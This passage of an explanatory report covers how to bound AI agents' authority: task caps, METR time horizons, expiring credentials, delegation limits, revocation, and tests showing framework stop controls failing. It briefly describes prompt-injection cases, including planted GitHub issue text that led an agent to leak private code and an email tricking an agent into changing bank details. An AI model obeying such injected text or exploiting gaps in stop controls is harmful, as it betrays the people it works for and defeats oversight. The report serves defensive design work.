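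Counting the time since the last review can mislead, because a glance resets the count as completely as a careful audit. Elapsed time also doesn't show how much the agents have done, since fifty agents can take 60,000 steps during the manager's lunch hour. The company could instead count steps or payments since the last review, so that reviews come sooner on busy days. The right interval between reviews depends on the stakes and on how much time the reviewer has.

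For the supplier accounts, the most useful cap is probably a shared limit on the number and value of payments, because a wrong payment is the most likely serious loss. A step cap would catch loops, and a limit on the time since the last review would catch an arrangement everyone had forgotten. A clock cap on each run would add little except an easy way to end a run that has hung.

### Why METR's time horizon is not a running time

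The best-known measure of the length of task an agent can handle is the "time horizon" from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports MIT Technology Review's remark that people often misinterpreted METR's chart. The most common mistake is to read a five-hour horizon as permission, or ability, to run unattended for five hours, and a company that does want a clock cap could make this mistake by taking the figure from METR.

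METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the page where it publishes its measurements, rejects that reading. The horizon measures how difficult a task is, using the time a skilled person needs as the scale. METR pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to attempt a set of tasks, and times them. It then runs each agent on the same tasks and fits a curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from the human time. The curve can be written as

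*p*(*t*) = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*k*)

where *t* is the time the task takes a person, *h* is the 50 per cent horizon and *k* sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the agent has an even chance. If *k* were 1, an agent with a 40-hour horizon would complete 80 per cent of tasks that take a person 10 hours and 20 per cent of those that take 160. The agent's own running time does not appear in the formula.

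METR says agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, partly because they take fewer actions. An agent working five times as fast would finish a task that takes a person 40 hours in eight hours. A manager who mistook the horizon for a running time and set a 40-hour cap would allow as much work as a person does in five weeks.

An agent can also run for a long time without having a long horizon. METR treats a thousand separate one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because many people could split the work. Similarly, an agent might process invoices all weekend without attempting anything that would take a bookkeeper more than ten minutes.

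The horizon has grown very quickly. The paper that introduced it, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa and colleagues, 2025), put Claude 3.7 Sonnet at around 50 minutes and found that the figure had doubled about every seven months since 2019. METR published its latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), on 20 November 2026. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) relays a report in The Information that recent models, including GPT-6 Astra, can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

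The longest time horizons are the least certain. In January 2026, METR (2026) disclosed that it had timed people on only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more and had estimated the rest. In May, it warned on its page that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks it then used. The November tasks are longer, but Faisal reports that most of their human times are also estimates. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, calculated that a systematic error as large as the differences between the people METR timed would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. A ten-hour estimate could then stand for anything from about 4 to 23 hours, but the doubling time moved by less than 10 per cent.

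The same multiple on the scale can also mean different increases in difficulty. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalysed results for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that 30-minute tasks are hardly more difficult for AI than 2-minute tasks. Moving from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than moving from 30 minutes to five hours.

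The figures also don't transfer directly to everyday work, since METR's main measurements use self-contained tasks that a computer can mark. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares estimates based on METR's chart with data on real work inside OpenAI and Google. At an 80 per cent success rate, the estimates are 33 times OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times Google's. Faisal's summary gives the internal figures as about 16 minutes at OpenAI, after an adjustment, and nine at Google. Naam derived the METR-style estimates from a different benchmark index, so the conversion may account for part of the gap. Even if the gap were half as large, a company would be unwise to rely on the chart to hand over a week's bookkeeping. The horizon can help a manager judge how large a task to delegate before checking the result, but not how many minutes to allow for it.

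### Caps in current products

Software for building agents commonly lets developers limit the number of turns, the running time and the spending. A turn is usually one response from the model and all the tool calls it requests, so a turn cap is looser than a step cap. If an agent requests six tool calls in each response, ten turns allow 60 steps.

Default caps have varied widely. In 2025, OpenAI's Agents SDK, a toolkit for developers, stopped a run with an error after ten turns unless the developer chose another number. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, offered a turn limit for unattended runs but set none by default. In interactive use, its default settings instead required users to approve each action.

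A low cap can also mislead a company about what its agent can do. METR puts a token limit and a time limit on its test runs, then checks whether the model had enough tokens. Without that check, an agent that ran out of tokens would look like one that could not do the task. A finance manager who sees half the runs fail should likewise find out whether the cap stopped them before concluding that the agent can't reconcile accounts.

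METR's tests also show that a time limit on each run does little to restrict total running time. METR launches six independent runs for every task, about 1,000 in all, and says that in theory the whole set needs only about a day. With a one-day limit on each run, the set could still use up to about 1,000 days of running time.

### What should happen at the limit

The program that enforces the cap can stop the agent at once, let it finish the current step, or have it return the work to a safe state and leave a written handover. Stopping at once is the strictest option, but it can do harm if the agent is halfway through a change.

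Suppose the company's database holds two records for the same haulage firm, and the manager asks the agent to merge them. The agent copies 400 unpaid invoices into the new record, cancels the originals, and then updates the payment schedule. If the cap halts it between the copying and the cancelling, every invoice exists twice, and Friday's payment run may pay the firm double. Letting the agent finish its current step wouldn't help if that step was the copying. A new run without a handover might copy the invoices again.

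A partial remedy is the database transaction, a group of changes that the database applies either completely or not at all. If the agent made the whole merge in one transaction and stopped halfway, the database would undo the partial merge. But many agents work through accounting software that saves each change immediately. A transaction also can't recall an email or a bank payment.

A safe state is one in which other people can use the records without knowing what the agent was doing. To reach one here, the agent would have to cancel the remaining originals or delete the copies. Both take steps, so the cap needs a reserve. With a limit of 300 steps, the program might warn the agent at 270 and from then on allow only calls that complete or reverse an open change. At 300 it would halt the agent even if a change were still open.

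The reserve has to be large enough for the longest clean-up. If the agent has to delete the copies one at a time in the accounting software, a reserve of 30 steps isn't enough to remove 400 copies. The agent should not begin the merge under that cap, and the program should check how many steps remain before it allows any change that would be dangerous to leave half done.

The handover should list what the agent finished, what it reversed, which replies it is waiting for and what still needs a decision. It should also include the program's log of tool calls, because the agent's account may be wrong. It should quote the manager's restrictions word for word from the original instructions, because automatic summaries dropped most of them in the compaction experiments.

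An orderly finish is the wrong choice if someone may have taken control of the agent, because it would give the attacker another 30 steps. *AGENTCAP* revokes all of an agent's permissions and isolates it once its trust score falls far enough. Stopping at once also suits a coding agent working on a private test copy, because a developer can throw the copy away. For the supplier accounts, the program should allow an orderly finish when the cap runs out normally and cut the agent off when it detects an attack. Jobs the agent has already started elsewhere may carry on after the cutoff. Someone in finance would then have to check the haulage firm's invoices by hand before Friday.

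## How expiring credentials work

A task cap works only while the runtime, the program that runs the agent, enforces it. An expiring credential adds a second limit, which the bank or accounting service the agent connects to enforces even if the runtime miscounts the agent's steps.

### One agent's access, step by step

Many online services grant access through OAuth 2.0, a standard that lets a program act for a user without learning the user's password. Suppose the finance manager uses it to connect the agent to the company's accounting service at 9 a.m. on Monday.

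1. The manager signs in to the issuer, the server that grants access. A page lists what the agent wants to do, such as read invoices, change ledger entries and schedule payments, and the manager clicks "Allow".
2. The issuer creates two credentials. The access token opens the accounting service and expires at ten o'clock. The refresh token lasts 30 days, and its only use is to obtain new access tokens from the issuer.
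3. The runtime attaches the access token to each of the agent's requests. The accounting service checks the issuer's signature, the actions the token covers and the expiry time.
4. At ten o'clock the access token lapses. Nobody has to send a message or change a setting, because the service compares the time in the token with its own clock.
5. The runtime sends the refresh token to the issuer and receives an access token that expires at eleven. Most software does this a few minutes early, so the work continues without a pause.

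Only the first step involves a person. If the agent runs day and night, the last three steps repeat every hour for 30 days, so the manager's one click produces 720 access tokens.

Some agents have no refresh token. Their runtime proves its identity to the issuer, for example with a key from the cloud provider, and requests a new access token whenever it needs one. The human approval then comes from the administrator who set up the arrangement, perhaps years earlier, and it may have no end date.

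An access token is often a short piece of signed text. In the system Suresh and Gao built, the text includes the agent, the action, the resource, the session, the number of calls allowed and the expiry time. Altering the expiry time would invalidate the signature. A service with the issuer's public key can check all this without contacting the issuer.

Developers often skip the whole procedure and give the agent a static key that works until someone replaces it. *Back to the Future*, an August 2026 post from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), says this is often the fastest way to get an agent working. But such a key doesn't prove who is using it, and people leave keys unprotected in configuration files and logs. The post argues that short-lived agents should have short-lived credentials.

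### Leases and the length of a term

Computing has long used rights that lapse unless their holders renew them. Gray and Cheriton (1989), in *Leases*, used the word "lease" for a contract that gives its holder certain rights over property for a fixed term. They were working on a file system in which workstations kept local copies of files from a central server. A local copy was quick to read but went out of date if someone changed the original.

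During a ten-second lease, the server did not let anyone change the file without the workstation's approval. The workstation could read its copy without checking with the server until the lease expired. If another user tried to change the file before then, the server requested approval from every leaseholder. If a workstation had crashed and couldn't respond, the server waited for its lease to expire and then made the change.

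A short lease therefore limits the damage of lost contact. The crashed workstation delays everyone else by ten seconds at most, whereas an hour-long lease could delay them by an hour. A long lease saves renewals, each of which costs a message and a reply. For a file that only one workstation uses, Gray and Cheriton's model gives the checking traffic, as a share of what it would be if the workstation checked before every read, as

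1 / (1 + *Rt*)

where *R* is the number of reads per second and *t* is the length of the lease in seconds. They measured 0.864 reads per second, so a ten-second lease cut the checking traffic to about 10 per cent. A 30-second lease would cut it to about 4 per cent. They suggested ten seconds, since total traffic on the server was then only 4.5 per cent higher than with a lease that never ended.

By the same formula, short tokens should add little to a busy agent's traffic. At 20 requests a minute, an agent renews a five-minute token about once every 100 requests and an hour-long token about once every 1,200. Renewals are at most about 1 per cent of traffic in both cases.

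A stronger reason to choose longer-lived tokens is that the issuer may break down. If it fails for 20 minutes, every agent with a five-minute token will stop, on average two and a half minutes into the outage. If tokens last an hour and the runtime renews them only when they expire, about a third of the agents will have their tokens expire during the outage, and the rest will keep working.

Gray and Cheriton designed leases for machines that crash or lose messages, and excluded machines that misbehave. A workstation voluntarily stopped using its copy when the lease ran out. Someone who steals an access token would not stop voluntarily, so the service has to enforce the expiry using its own clock. If the bank's clock is ten minutes slow, the bank accepts every token for ten minutes too long.

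### Expiry compared with revocation

Revoking a credential can end access immediately, but someone has to order the revocation, and every service that would accept the credential has to be notified. This is harder with signed tokens, because a service can verify them without contacting the issuer and so may keep accepting a token after it has been revoked. AARC's *Recommendations for token lifetimes*, guidance for research infrastructures that exchange data, warns that signed tokens might not be revocable unless operators take additional measures. IDPro, an association of identity specialists, considers real-time revocation ideal and choosing a credential lifetime necessary for organisations that lack it.

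The Andrew file system, which Gray and Cheriton discuss, shows what can happen when a notice goes missing. Its prototype checked with the server each time a workstation opened a file, which overloaded the server as the system grew. In the later version, workstations relied on their copies until the server notified them of a change. If the server could not reach a workstation, it allowed the change anyway, and the workstation might keep using old data without any sign of a fault. The designers limited the problem by having workstations poll the server every ten minutes.

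A service that accepts tokens has much the same choices.

| How the service checks a token | If it loses contact with the issuer | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Asks the issuer about every request | It must refuse requests or accept them unchecked | A message and a reply for each request |
| Accepts the token until it expires | A withdrawn token works until its expiry | Regular renewals |
| Accepts the token until a notice arrives | A withdrawn token may work indefinitely | Every notice must get through |

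An issuer can also end access by declining to renew it. Gray and Cheriton proposed this for widely shared files. The server would periodically broadcast an extension of all the leases, and when somebody wanted to change a file, the server would leave that file out of the next broadcast and wait for its leases to expire. If the finance manager withdraws consent by notifying the issuer at 14:10, an agent with five-minute tokens will lose access by 14:15, even if the bank never receives a notice.

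An agent can still pay a fraudster before a five-minute token expires, so a company should use both expiry and revocation. Suresh and Gao's gateway checks whether a token has expired or been revoked before each call.

### Delegation to other agents

Agents often delegate work to other agents, and a careless system would let them get around their own deadlines this way. An agent whose token expires at six could start a second agent with a token that lasts until next week and leave it to finish the work. To prevent this, systems usually require that a child agent's credential expire no later than its parent's.

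Suppose the finance department has three agents. A coordinator receives its authority from the manager and delegates invoice matching to a second agent, which asks a third to look up suppliers' bank details.

| Agent | Receives authority from | Expiry requested | Latest expiry allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coordinator | Manager | 18:00 | 18:00 |
| Invoice matcher | Coordinator | 17:30 | 18:00 |
| Supplier checker | Invoice matcher | 19:00 | 17:30 |

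The supplier checker can't have a token that lasts until 19:00, or even until 18:00, because the invoice matcher had access only until 17:30. An issuer could shorten the request to 17:30, but Suresh and Gao's system rejects any request that would widen authority. It also reduces with each link the number of further delegations allowed, so the chain can't grow forever.

Comparing expiry times isn't enough if someone revokes a credential in the middle of the chain. If the manager revokes the coordinator's token at 17:00, the supplier checker's token still has a valid signature and 30 minutes left. A service that checked only that token would accept it, but Suresh and Gao's gateway checks every link back to the original grant and refuses the request if any has been revoked. It also checks each child token against its parent's limits at the time of delegation, so if the coordinator later renewed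 its token until 20:00, the supplier checker's would still expire at 17:30.

*A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (Tallam, 2026) states more generally that an agent may do only what every link in its chain permits, and that lapsed permissions do not count. Each permission expires separately, so the invoice matcher could keep the right to read the ledger all afternoon but lose the right to edit it at noon. Tallam's test version of the decision engine needed only a few microseconds per decision, so speed is a weak reason for omitting the check.

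An agent can receive authority through more than one chain of delegation. For example, the purchasing department might also use the supplier checker, under its own manager's authority. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026) describes VERA, a system that withdraws one chain of authority but keeps the shared agent's access for as long as another independent chain remains valid. The supplier checker would stop working for finance but continue for purchasing, provided that the services could tell which department each request was for.

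### How much a stolen token allows

Short-lived tokens are safer mainly because a thief has less time to use them. A token stolen at a random moment in its life has, on average, half its life left, so a thief who makes *r* requests a minute with a token that lasts *L* minutes can make an average of *rL*/2 requests. At 20 requests a minute, that is 600 requests with an hour-long token and 50 with a five-minute one.

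Short-lived tokens have a greater advantage if the thief needs time to find the token, send it somewhere and start using it. If this takes three minutes, three-fifths of stolen five-minute tokens will have expired by then, and the rest will have one minute left on average. The average usable time over all thefts is 0.4 minutes, or eight requests at 20 per minute. For a token lifetime of *L* minutes and a shorter delay of *D* minutes, the average usable time is (*L* − *D*)²/(2*L*) minutes.

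| Token's life | Average time left | Requests if used at once | Requests after a 3-minute delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 days | 45 days | about 1.3 million | about 1.3 million |
| 60 minutes | 30 minutes | 600 | about 540 |
| 5 minutes | 2.5 minutes | 50 | 8 |
| 30 seconds | 15 seconds | 5 | 0 |

These figures are for a token stolen at a random point in its life. A thief who copies tokens as the issuer creates them can use them for their full life, which doubles the figures in the third column. An hour-long token found in last month's log files is useless because it has expired. The thief may also work faster than the agent did. At 600 requests a minute, a five-minute token allows 1,500 requests on average, unless the service limits the rate.

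Even the smallest of these numbers may be too high for payments, because one large transfer is enough to cause serious harm. A short-lived credential therefore also needs a cap on payments, such as Suresh and Gao's limit of one transfer.

### When the thief can renew

All this protection disappears if the thief also takes the refresh token, because access then lasts until that token's 30-day lifetime ends. On average the thief has 15 days left, enough for 432,000 requests at 20 a minute, whether each access token lasts an hour or five minutes. Companies sometimes shorten their access tokens but leave the refresh token in the same unprotected file, which adds very little protection.

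One defence is to tie the token to a secret key. Under a standard called DPoP, the runtime uses the key to sign a fresh proof for every request, and the service rejects a token that arrives without one. In Silverlock's *The Agent Access Model*, a security design on the blog of the network company Cloudflare, the runtime holds this key and never shows it to the model. A copied token is then useless by itself, so its lifetime matters much less. The proof covers the web address and the type of request but not the contents, such as the amount of a payment, so the runtime must ensure that it sends exactly the request it approved.

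Some issuers also replace the refresh token each time the runtime uses it. If an issuer receives the old token again, it can assume that two parties hold copies, and it can cancel the whole series.

Neither measure helps when an attacker misleads the agent, because the attacker doesn't need the token. For example, an attacker could email the agent and persuade it to change a supplier's bank details, and the agent would make the request with its own valid credentials. If the token expired halfway through, the runtime would renew it and sign the proof as usual. Renewal would fail only if the issuer had a reason to refuse.

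*Agent Authenticator* (Ganesan, 2026) lists some incidents in which expiring credentials would have helped and others in which they would not. In 2025, someone planted instructions in a public issue on GitHub, the code-sharing site, and an agent that read them copied material from private projects into a public one. Nobody had stolen the agent's token, and the attack would have worked even if the token had lasted only five minutes. In another attack that year, malicious software packages collected 2,349 credentials from 1,079 developers' machines. Expiry would have helped in that case, provided that the packages could not also copy a means of renewing the credentials.

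### How many credentials leak, and how many still work

Long-lived credentials are common in the available measurements. Ganesan cites an analysis of 5,205 open-source servers for the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to tools. It found that 88 per cent of the servers needed credentials and 53 per cent relied on static keys or personal access tokens, while only 8.5 per cent used OAuth.

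Ganesan also cites a survey of public GitHub code that found 28.65 million newly leaked secrets in 2025, with leaks of keys for AI services up 81 per cent. In configuration files for MCP tools, the survey found 24,008 secrets, of which 2,117 (about 9 per cent) still worked. An hour-long token would almost never have been among the working ones, because it would have expired before the surveyors found the file.

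Neither count measures how long a leaked key survives, because a key that works on the day of a test may have leaked that morning or a year before. The counts also don't show how soon thieves try a key (the delay *D* in the arithmetic above), which matters a great deal for choosing a token's lifetime. If thieves' software tries each key within seconds, a company should plan for 50 requests from a five-minute token instead of eight. If thieves usually take a day, an hour-long token is nearly as safe as a five-minute one, and both are far safer than a static key.

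### Long tasks as a series of renewals

Several designs from 2026 aim to give agents short-lived credentials without interrupting long tasks. They divide each task into short periods and check some conditions at each renewal.

In Silverlock's design, someone approves a template for a kind of task, such as the nightly reconciliation of two ledgers. Each run receives a credential that expires no later than the task ends. The issuer can renew the credential during the run, but only within the limits it set at the start, and no renewal can extend the task's maximum lifetime. A month-end reconciliation that ran for its full four-hour limit on ten-minute tokens would use 24 tokens in a row.

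These renewals can depend on what has happened during the task. Silverlock's system removes permissions after certain events. For example, an agent that has read confidential accounts may lose the right to contact outsiders, and the next token doesn't restore it. The issuer and the checkpoints write to a shared log, so an auditor could see what the agent was allowed to do at each stage.

After four hours, the agent needs a new task to continue. But Silverlock lets a scheduler start tasks on a person's standing authority, as it does every night for the example reconciliation. The maximum lifetime therefore limits the length of each run, but the nightly runs can continue indefinitely. People make decisions when they create or change the template, or when a risky action needs specific approval.

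In Ganesan's design, a person signs a mandate with a passkey, a login that requires a fingerprint or similar gesture. The mandate names the agent's key, the services and actions it covers, the actions that need fresh approval, and the date the mandate itself expires. Until then, the agent can obtain short-lived tokens by itself, so a month's work would use many short permissions under one human signature. A separate program signs a record of every action it allows or refuses and links each record to the one before, so that a deletion leaves a visible gap. Ganesan has not yet built the full system.

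Kim and Kim (2026), in *Access Controlled Website Interaction for Agentic AI with Delegated Critical Tasks*, built a working prototype for websites that sets two time limits based on how far the user trusts the agent. In their sample settings, a highly trusted agent must authenticate again after two hours and has a final deadline after one day. The limits are one hour and 12 hours for a medium-trust agent, and five minutes and six hours for a low-trust agent. The user starts each delegation, and the system refuses an agent that asks for the same key twice.

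The word "lease" has also come back. Project Navi, a company that responded to NIST's consultation on agents, proposed a "capability-lease" model for agents that write software, along with a procedure for obtaining a person's informed consent.

### Where the standards stand

Most of the technical parts are available. The table lists the standards most relevant to expiring credentials for agents and draws mainly on Silverlock's account.

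| Standard | Status | What it provides |
|---|---|---|
| OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange | Published January 2020 | Exchanges a token for a narrower one and can record who delegated to whom |
| DPoP | Published September 2023 | Ties a token to a key |
| MCP authorization | Revised July 2026 | Applies OAuth to remote tools, without rules for individual tools |
| AAuth | Ninth draft, July 2026 | Gives each agent its own identity, with optional missions and tool permissions |

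Token Exchange can produce a narrower token, but the issuer's policy determines what the token grants, so a company that wants the delegation rule has to make sure its issuer applies it. Similar choices arise when agents communicate with each other. In *Security Analysis of Agentic AI Communication Protocols*, Louck, Stulman and Dvir (2025) report that A2A, Google's protocol for communication between agents, uses OAuth and short-lived signed tokens. They list insufficiently fine-grained permissions among its known weaknesses.

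NIST's work on agents is at an earlier stage. In February 2026, Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, outlined a possible project on applying identity standards to agents. The paper drew more than 600 formal responses, according to Galluzzo (2026), in *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*. The project's page, NCCoE's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, still invites comments and leaves open whether the outcome will be a demonstration or something else. ("SI" stands for "super intelligence", the page's term for AI.)

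General guidance on tokens has advanced further. On 15 September, NIST (2026) finalised guidelines on protecting access tokens from misuse. The guidelines recommend how US federal agencies and cloud providers should issue, verify and revoke tokens (Jadhav, 2026, *NIST and CISA finalize token security guidance for federal cloud systems*).

Payments are less settled. Mastercard's Agent Pay already lets agents pay on a user's behalf, but Kim and Kim note that it works only within Mastercard's system. A signed mandate like Ganesan's could in principle authorise any bank to pay invoices from 40 named suppliers, up to £20,000 a month, until 31 March. Banks would first have to agree on a format, and they would have to check the expiry date before each payment.

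### Automatic renewal and reauthorization

Automatic renewal limits the damage from theft and lost contact, but it provides no human oversight. An agent with five-minute tokens uses 288 a day, or 105,120 a year. If the issuer checks only that the refresh token is valid, all of them rest on a single human decision. An auditor who saw a two-minute-old credential might conclude that someone had recently approved the work, when the only approval was given months earlier.

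Renewals are more useful if the issuer checks other facts first. Kolhe's agent, which read customer data after its owner had left the company, would have lost access on day 30 if the issuer had consulted the staff directory before each renewal. With five-minute tokens, access would have ended within five minutes of the personnel department updating the directory. But an automatic check covers only the conditions that somebody wrote in advance.

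Some login systems weaken even the outer limit by extending the refresh token whenever the software uses it, so a 30-day token expires only after 30 days of inactivity. This cuts off agents that nobody uses anymore, but an agent that pays invoices every day keeps its access indefinitely, even though it most needs a review.

AARC's guidance does not cover long sessions "with the user present only initially" if the ordinary refresh procedure can't support them. Agents often work this way. If a person is to decide again whether to renew access, the issuer needs to set a fixed date after which it refuses every renewal until it receives new consent.

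The agent must also be unable to give that consent itself. NIST reports that people commonly give agents their own login details. An agent that can sign in as the finance manager could open the consent page and click "Allow", and the issuer would record this as a human decision. A passkey on the manager's phone makes this much harder, because approval requires a physical gesture on a device the agent doesn't control. The passkey proves that somebody made the gesture, though the manager may not have read the request.

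The finance department could issue five-minute tokens under a consent that ends after 30 days. If a thief copied a token on day 12, it would stop working within five minutes unless the thief could renew it. On day 30 the issuer would refuse the next renewal, and the agent would stop paying suppliers until the manager decided to let it continue.

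## What can continue after authority has ended

When the issuer refuses the renewal on day 30, the agent can no longer send the bank new instructions. But the agent schedules each payment for its due date, so the bank may already hold instructions for the next two weeks. It would have accepted them while the token was valid, and it may not check the token again before it sends the money. Suppliers could keep receiving payments after the manager's consent has ended.

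"The agent has stopped" can refer to four different events, which may happen weeks apart.

| What has ended | What this establishes | What may still happen |
|---|---|---|
| The credential | Services that check it refuse new requests | The bank sends a payment it accepted earlier |
| The agent's process | The program no longer runs on that machine | Another agent keeps matching invoices elsewhere |
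| The delegated work | No other agent or job is working on the task | A mail server delivers an email it was holding |
| All further effects | Nothing the agent started can change anything more | Nothing new, but earlier payments stand |

The person responsible for a time limit usually wants all further effects of the agent's actions to end. This is the hardest ending to confirm, because it depends on every service the agent has used. Even then, the agent may keep information it has already read. Zhou and Zhang point out that a stored copy can survive the loss of access to its source, so an agent that copied a payroll file may still have it after its access expires.

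### A payment that survives three stop signals

*Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) describes a task that continues even though every available sign suggests it has stopped. In a version adapted to the supplier accounts, the finance agent asks a payment provider to reserve £8,000 for a haulage firm and queues a message for a remote worker, a separate program that completes payments. The manager then cancels the task. The system confirms the cancellation, the issuer revokes the agent's token and the agent's process exits. But the message is still in the queue, so the remote worker reads it and turns the reservation into a payment.

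All three signs were accurate, but none guaranteed that the work had stopped. Under the MCP and A2A protocols, some of the underlying work may continue after a cancellation is confirmed. Revoking a token invalidates only that credential, and a provider that checked the token when it made the reservation may not check it again when it pays. When a process exits, that shows only that one program has ended.

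Santos-Grueiro found the same kind of gap in products already in use. Of 17 fixed security advisories for three agent products, five concerned approvals that survived a change in the facts behind them. In the other 12, the approval had never covered what the product did. Santos-Grueiro also tested LangChain, a popular toolkit for building agents, by changing an approval or a related fact after the model had requested a write but before the software carried it out. The standard software made 28 writes without authority, and a check at the moment of writing blocked all 28. The model had no turn between the change and the write, so even a perfectly obedient model could not have stopped the writes.

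### Closing every route

A check at the moment of writing protects one action at one service. To end a whole task, Zhu and Wang propose a procedure that covers every service involved:

1. A central ledger retires the authority at the root of the task, in this case the finance department's. Nobody can then use it to issue credentials, delegate work or widen permissions.
2. Each service installs a block and refuses any later work that depends on the retired authority. It applies the block at the last point where it can still prevent the action, such as when a reservation is about to become a payment.
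3. The services account for every message in transit. Each message has a unique number, and the records must show that a service accepted it, refused it or let it expire.
4. A worker that finance shares with the purchasing department can go on working for purchasing. It may finish a piece of finance's work only if purchasing's own current authority covers exactly the same operation.

Tracking messages matters because two services can both correctly report that they have nothing pending. The provider may check its outgoing queue just before it sends a message, and the bank may check its incoming queue just before the message arrives.

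The services can't all install their blocks at once. If the bank accepts a payment after the ledger retires the authority but before the bank's own block is in place, the payment stands and the bank must record a receipt for it. The procedure then reports one of three results: the old authority can no longer be used to start a new action, some work is still open, or the evidence is insufficient. It never changes insufficient evidence to success just because time has passed.

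Zhu and Wang tested the procedure in 17 scenarios on a local program, using harmless records in place of real actions. All 17 ended as they predicted. Seven involved an action that the worker had scheduled before the controller tried to stop it.

| What the controller did | Scenarios | What happened to the late action |
|---|---|---|
| Cancelled the task | 2 | The service accepted it both times |
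| Cancelled the task and closed the root authority | 1 | The service accepted it |
| Also blocked that authority at the service | 2 | The service refused it both times |
| Used the block, then restarted the system or left a program with outdated records | 2 | The service refused it both times |

In the comparison, the block at the service was the step that stopped the action. No real banks or mail services took part, so the comparison doesn't show how often they leave such work behind.

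The guarantee also requires the company to register every service, queue and other route through which the work could produce an effect. This is hard to do, since a finance department, for example, could easily overlook an automatic export that a former employee set up. If a registered service can't list its pending work or install a block, the procedure reports insufficient evidence. An unregistered route is more dangerous, because the procedure could report that the task has ended while work continues there.

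The procedure also does not undo anything. If the bank has already paid the haulage firm, recovering the money is a separate action that needs its own authority. An expired token counts as evidence only if the limit also covers work that the token started.

### What stop controls do in agent frameworks

Many companies build agents on a framework, a software toolkit that may include an approval pause, a cancel command and a timeout. *Stop Means Stop* (Khan, 2026) tested whether these controls prevent actions in six open-source frameworks. The tests used small programs without a language model, so the results depended only on the framework. Each program logged when an action took effect, and Khan compared that time with when the control should have prevented it.

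| Framework | Action during an approval pause | Repeated action after resuming | Late action after cancellation | Late action after a timeout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LangGraph | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| LangGraph.js | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Microsoft Agent Framework | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| LlamaIndex Workflows | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| OpenAI Agents SDK | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| CrewAI | Has no such pause | No result | Yes | Reported the timeout only after the action |

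The approval pauses failed because they stopped only one branch of the work. If the agent had started another action in the same step, that action went ahead while the person was still deciding, and a refusal came too late to stop it. CrewAI avoided this failure only because it asks for a person's review after the tool has run.

In 1,000 randomly generated LangGraph workflows, all 577 actions in the same step as a pause for approval ran despite the pause. None of the 331 parallel actions in later steps ran, nor did any of the 363 actions that depended on the approval. A developer can therefore keep consequential actions from running during the pause by putting them in a different step from the approval request.

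Whether cancellation worked depended on a technical detail that a manager would never see. In three of the Python frameworks, a tool stopped cleanly if it ran in a form the framework could interrupt. When the same tool ran on a separate thread, the framework reported that it had cancelled the run, but the tool still acted afterwards. LangGraph.js, a JavaScript framework, had the same problem even without a separate thread.

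Timeouts varied most. LangGraph and Microsoft's framework had no built-in timeout for a whole run, so Khan used the programming language's standard one, and actions still took effect after the deadline. OpenAI's toolkit did not let developers attach its timeout to a tool it couldn't interrupt. This is inconvenient for developers, but better than a deadline that doesn't work. A finance department that caps a run at one hour should therefore ask what happens to a payment request already under way at minute 60.

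It is less clear how often this matters in practice. Khan ran four language models on LangGraph with three tasks chosen because they tended to trigger the problem. An action went ahead during the approval pause in 215 of 1,200 runs, including 133 of 300 with GPT-4o and none of 300 with a DeepSeek model. On a standard set of customer-service tasks, the models usually took one action at a time. None of their 71 batches of calls needing approval also contained a harmless lookup, the combination that had caused the problem. However, GPT-4o put two consequential actions together in 9 of its 52 batches. The risk in ordinary work is probably lower than 215 in 1,200, but it depends on how the model behaves and could change when the company replaces the model.

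Users have run into some of these failures too. Khan found 13 direct reports in the frameworks' public issue trackers. The reports on cancellation and resuming match the probes closely. The five on approval pauses describe the missing safeguard, but none describes an action that went ahead during a pause.

### One gate for every action

Khan's repair is a separate program called SoundGate. A tool must get the gate's release before it acts on the outside world. If an action needs approval, the gate holds it until someone decides, and if that person rejects it, the gate continues to block it. The gate releases the same action only once per run, and after someone cancels a run, it blocks everything the run submits. A leftover thread may keep calculating, but it can't complete a payment.

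When Khan repeated the 1,200 model runs with the gate in place, no action went ahead during a pause. The gate added about a millisecond to each write. It can also set a time limit for answering a request. In one test with a limit of half a second, the gate refused the action when the time ran out, and a valid approval that arrived later did not reverse the refusal.

All of this requires every effect to pass through the gate. If a developer forgets to connect a tool, it acts without approval. Khan's strongest safeguard uses the operating system to block all network traffic from the agent's tools except to the gate, so a forgotten tool produces an error instead of an unapproved payment. Tools that act through shared files or the computer's memory need further restrictions.

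The gate also can't recall an action it has already released. If it approved the haulage firm's reservation and the message to the remote worker at noon, cancelling the run at one o'clock won't remove the message from the provider's queue. The company would need the gate to stop new actions. It would also need a block at the provider, as in Zhu and Wang's procedure, to stop those already in progress.

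### When authority ends too soon

Expiry can also interrupt work that the owner still wants. *Nexus* (Chang and Zhou, 2026) tested this on an emulated Android phone connected to the paper's agent platform. The server queued a command to open the phone's settings. In six runs the phone kept its valid credential, and in six others the server replaced the credential while the phone still held the old one.

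The phone completed all six commands within about ten seconds with the retained credential, but none with the old credential. Its software retries after a lost connection but stops when the server rejects its credential, so waiting would not have helped. Once the experimenters paired the phone with the server again, it completed all six original commands.

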